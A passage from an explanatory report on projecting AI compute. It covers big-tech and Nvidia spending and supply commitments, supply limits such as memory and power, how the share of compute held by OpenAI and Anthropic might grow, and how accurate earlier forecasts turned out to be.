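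A total for four companies also leaves out other large buyers. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres. Adding its 2026 plan would raise the total by about 12%. The total can also miss spending through joint ventures. Meta's joint venture in Louisiana and a similar project in Texas are together expected to cost $41 billion, and the outside investors' 80% share, nearly $33 billion, may never appear in Meta's capital expenditure.

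Adding more companies can introduce double counting. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries" (quoted in Fitzgerald), which suggests that its capital expenditure includes some capacity leased from other companies. If a neocloud buys chips and leases them to Microsoft, adding the two companies' spending may count those chips twice. Fiscal years can also differ. Oracle's ends in May, so its yearly guidance doesn't match the calendar-year figures for Amazon, Google and Meta.

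The four companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google says its spending will "increase significantly". Outsiders have put numbers on this:

| Source | Companies covered | Capital expenditure in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | About $1 trillion |
| Bank of America | "Hyperscalers" | Up to $1.16 trillion |
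| Nvidia | Top five hyperscalers | $1.3 trillion |

The Bank of America estimate comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also reports that the bank expects this spending to exceed the cash the companies generate by about $163 billion. The companies would have to cover the gap by borrowing or using savings. Nvidia's figure is the highest, and Nvidia benefits if investors and suppliers expect high spending.

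### Reading commitments already signed

A signed contract is usually better evidence than a forecast, but researchers need to check who has promised to pay whom. Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments in October 2026. This is money that it has agreed to pay for components and manufacturing capacity. Its commitments were $95 billion in January, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule for the $390 billion:

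| Nvidia's fiscal year | Due | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion | 18% |
| Fiscal 2028 | $203 billion | 52% |
| Fiscal 2029 | $92 billion | 24% |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's purchase commitments are promises to its suppliers, not orders from its customers. If customers buy fewer chips than Nvidia expects, it still owes suppliers the money. This happened on a small scale after the H20 restrictions of 2025, when Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchases it had already agreed to make. The commitments also don't show which companies will own the finished chips.

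They do show how much Nvidia expects to sell. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if it meets its guidance for the last quarter, and it expects 75% more in fiscal 2028, or about $741 billion. At its expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, the cost of those sales would be:

$741 billion × 27% to 28% = $200 billion to $208 billion

This cost is almost exactly the $203 billion that Nvidia has agreed to pay suppliers in fiscal 2028. The match is partly luck. The same calculation for the last quarter of fiscal 2027 gives a cost of $36 billion to $38 billion, but $69 billion of commitments are due that quarter. Nvidia often pays for parts well before it sells the chips, so a year's payments can't be converted directly into that year's sales. The two figures for fiscal 2028 also aren't independent, since Nvidia made both the forecast and the purchases.

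The commitments have grown much faster than the likely number of chips. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to buying memory for several years ahead. Memory accounted for $160 billion of the commitments in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Some of the increase may also reflect higher prices for the same amount of memory.

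Nvidia has other obligations that researchers should not add to the $390 billion. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments connected with the Ohio campus, for example, but it will pay only if its partners don't. ABC Color reports that Nvidia has not yet had to pay anything under its guarantees.

Buyers' commitments are more useful for projecting ownership. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its expected capital expenditure for 2026. But these commitments cover several years and include energy as well as equipment. Google also buys parts for TPU systems that it sells to others, so some of the money will pay for chips that Google won't own.

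An announced number of chips is even more useful. In August, Nvidia said that Amazon would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, or about 250,000 a quarter. If all of them were only as fast as a B300, they would equal about 5 million H100s, roughly as much compute as Google owned at the end of 2025.

### Applying supply limits

However much companies plan to spend, the scarcest part limits how many chips manufacturers can make:

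maximum number of chips = lowest value, across all parts, of (supply of the part ÷ amount needed per chip)

Suppose there is enough memory for 10 million chips and enough packaging capacity for 8 million. Manufacturers can then make 8 million, and doubling the supply of memory would not let them make more.

Supply limits Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028. In August the company said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, apparently of its revenue, but that it expected growth of only about 70% because of limited supply. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, told analysts that demand was "much greater", according to Fortune (2026). In November Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. On revenue of $424 billion, the difference between 75% growth and a doubling is $106 billion.

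Memory appears to be one of the tightest limits. Micron, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of its output for the next year, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). Because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need the same kind of memory, Nvidia's long-term purchases may also limit how many of those chips the two companies can get. If so, those purchases would affect who owns compute as well as how much there is.

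Supply limits are most useful for projecting a year or two ahead, because manufacturers respond to high demand but need time to build factories. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that Kinsus, which makes the base layers on which chips are mounted, plans to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level.

Electricity may take longer. Akimitsu cites research showing that a typical new US power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid. If power is the tightest limit, chip sales could keep growing while more chips sit unused, and estimates based on sales would increasingly overstate the compute in operation.

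### Projecting a developer's share

To project how concentrated the use of compute will become, a researcher has to compare a developer's growth with the world's:

share after *t* years = share now × (developer's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^*t*

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic, estimating that together they had 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's had tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, the pair's share would grow by a third every year and double in 2.4 years. The essay rounds this to 2.5 years, which would take a starting share of 20% to about 80% within five years.

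There is some evidence that OpenAI can keep growing quickly. The essay reports OpenAI's own forecast that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and its compute would grow faster because newer chips do more work per watt. But in August 2026 Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, with deployments continuing through 2030. OpenAI would need a lot of compute from other chip makers, or faster deliveries, to have 12 gigawatts running by the end of 2027.

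The growth rates can't both continue for long. The table starts from a 20% share and shows how everyone else's compute would have to change if they did.

| Year | OpenAI's and Anthropic's share | Yearly growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 112% | Impossible |

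Well before year 6, the two developers would be competing with every other user for nearly all new chips. Google, Meta and Microsoft own many of those chips and have their own uses for them, so they would probably stop renting them out long before their own growth fell to 1.3 times.

Manufacturers could also make more chips. If everyone else's compute kept growing 2.75 times a year while OpenAI's and Anthropic's grew fourfold, the two companies would hold 62% of the world's compute after five years instead of 84%. By then, the world's compute would be growing about 3.4 times a year instead of three.

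According to the essay, production is unlikely to keep up. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can quadruple their own only if the total also quadruples. By the essay's calculation, capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. The essay puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's economic output, so $8 trillion would be nearly 8% of today's output. The essay concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

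If spending stopped growing, the stock of compute would still increase, because companies would keep adding chips. The leading developers' share might then settle well below 80%, or it might keep rising if they outbid other users. The formula can't predict which, because it takes both growth rates as given and doesn't model how one affects the other.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The table compares companies' and analysts' original forecasts with what happened. It compares the January 2026 guidance with the latest guidance instead, because the year's results are not yet complete.

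| Forecast | Date made | Forecast value | Outcome | Outcome compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's capital expenditure, 2025 | February 2025 | $75 billion | About $90 billion | +20% |
| Meta's capital expenditure, 2025 | January 2025 | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | +15% |
| Four companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | January 2026 | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion expected | About +14% |
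| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to January 2026 | November 2025 | $65 billion | $68.1 billion | +5% |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to July 2026 (analysts) | August 2026 | $92.2 billion | $96.2 billion | +4% |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to October 2026 | August 2026 | $108 billion | $115.8 billion | +7% |

Every forecast was too low. In August Nvidia gave a margin of 2% either way for the quarter to October, and the result exceeded its forecast by more than three times that margin. Forecasts for a year missed by more than forecasts for a quarter. Companies have reason to forecast cautiously, because investors punish them for falling short.

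Adding 10% or 15% to every new forecast to correct for this would be risky. All six come from the same two years of rapid growth, so they are not independent tests, and none shows how the methods perform in a downturn. Microsoft's cut in October is a small example of guidance being revised down.

Long-range forecasts have done much worse. During Nvidia's fiscal 2024, Morningstar projected that the company's data-centre revenue would grow about 21% a year, from an expected $46 billion that year to $100 billion in fiscal 2028. Revenue passed $100 billion in fiscal 2025, three years early, and reached $107.6 billion in the single quarter to October 2026.

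It can be hard to judge a forecast when sources disagree about the period it covers. In November 2025 Nvidia said it could see $500 billion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips. *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of its call with investors, gives the period as early 2025 to the end of 2026, while Fortune described the figure as spending over the next 14 months. From February 2025 to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $465 billion, so it should pass $500 billion before the end of 2026. If the period began in November 2025, the total so far is only $334 billion, and Nvidia would need far more than its current guidance to reach $500 billion in time. Data-centre revenue also includes some older chips, so both totals slightly overstate revenue from Blackwell and Rubin.

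Errors of this size matter more for projected shares than for projected spending. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 4, a 10% difference, while the world's compute still tripled each year, their share after five years would be 50% instead of 84%.
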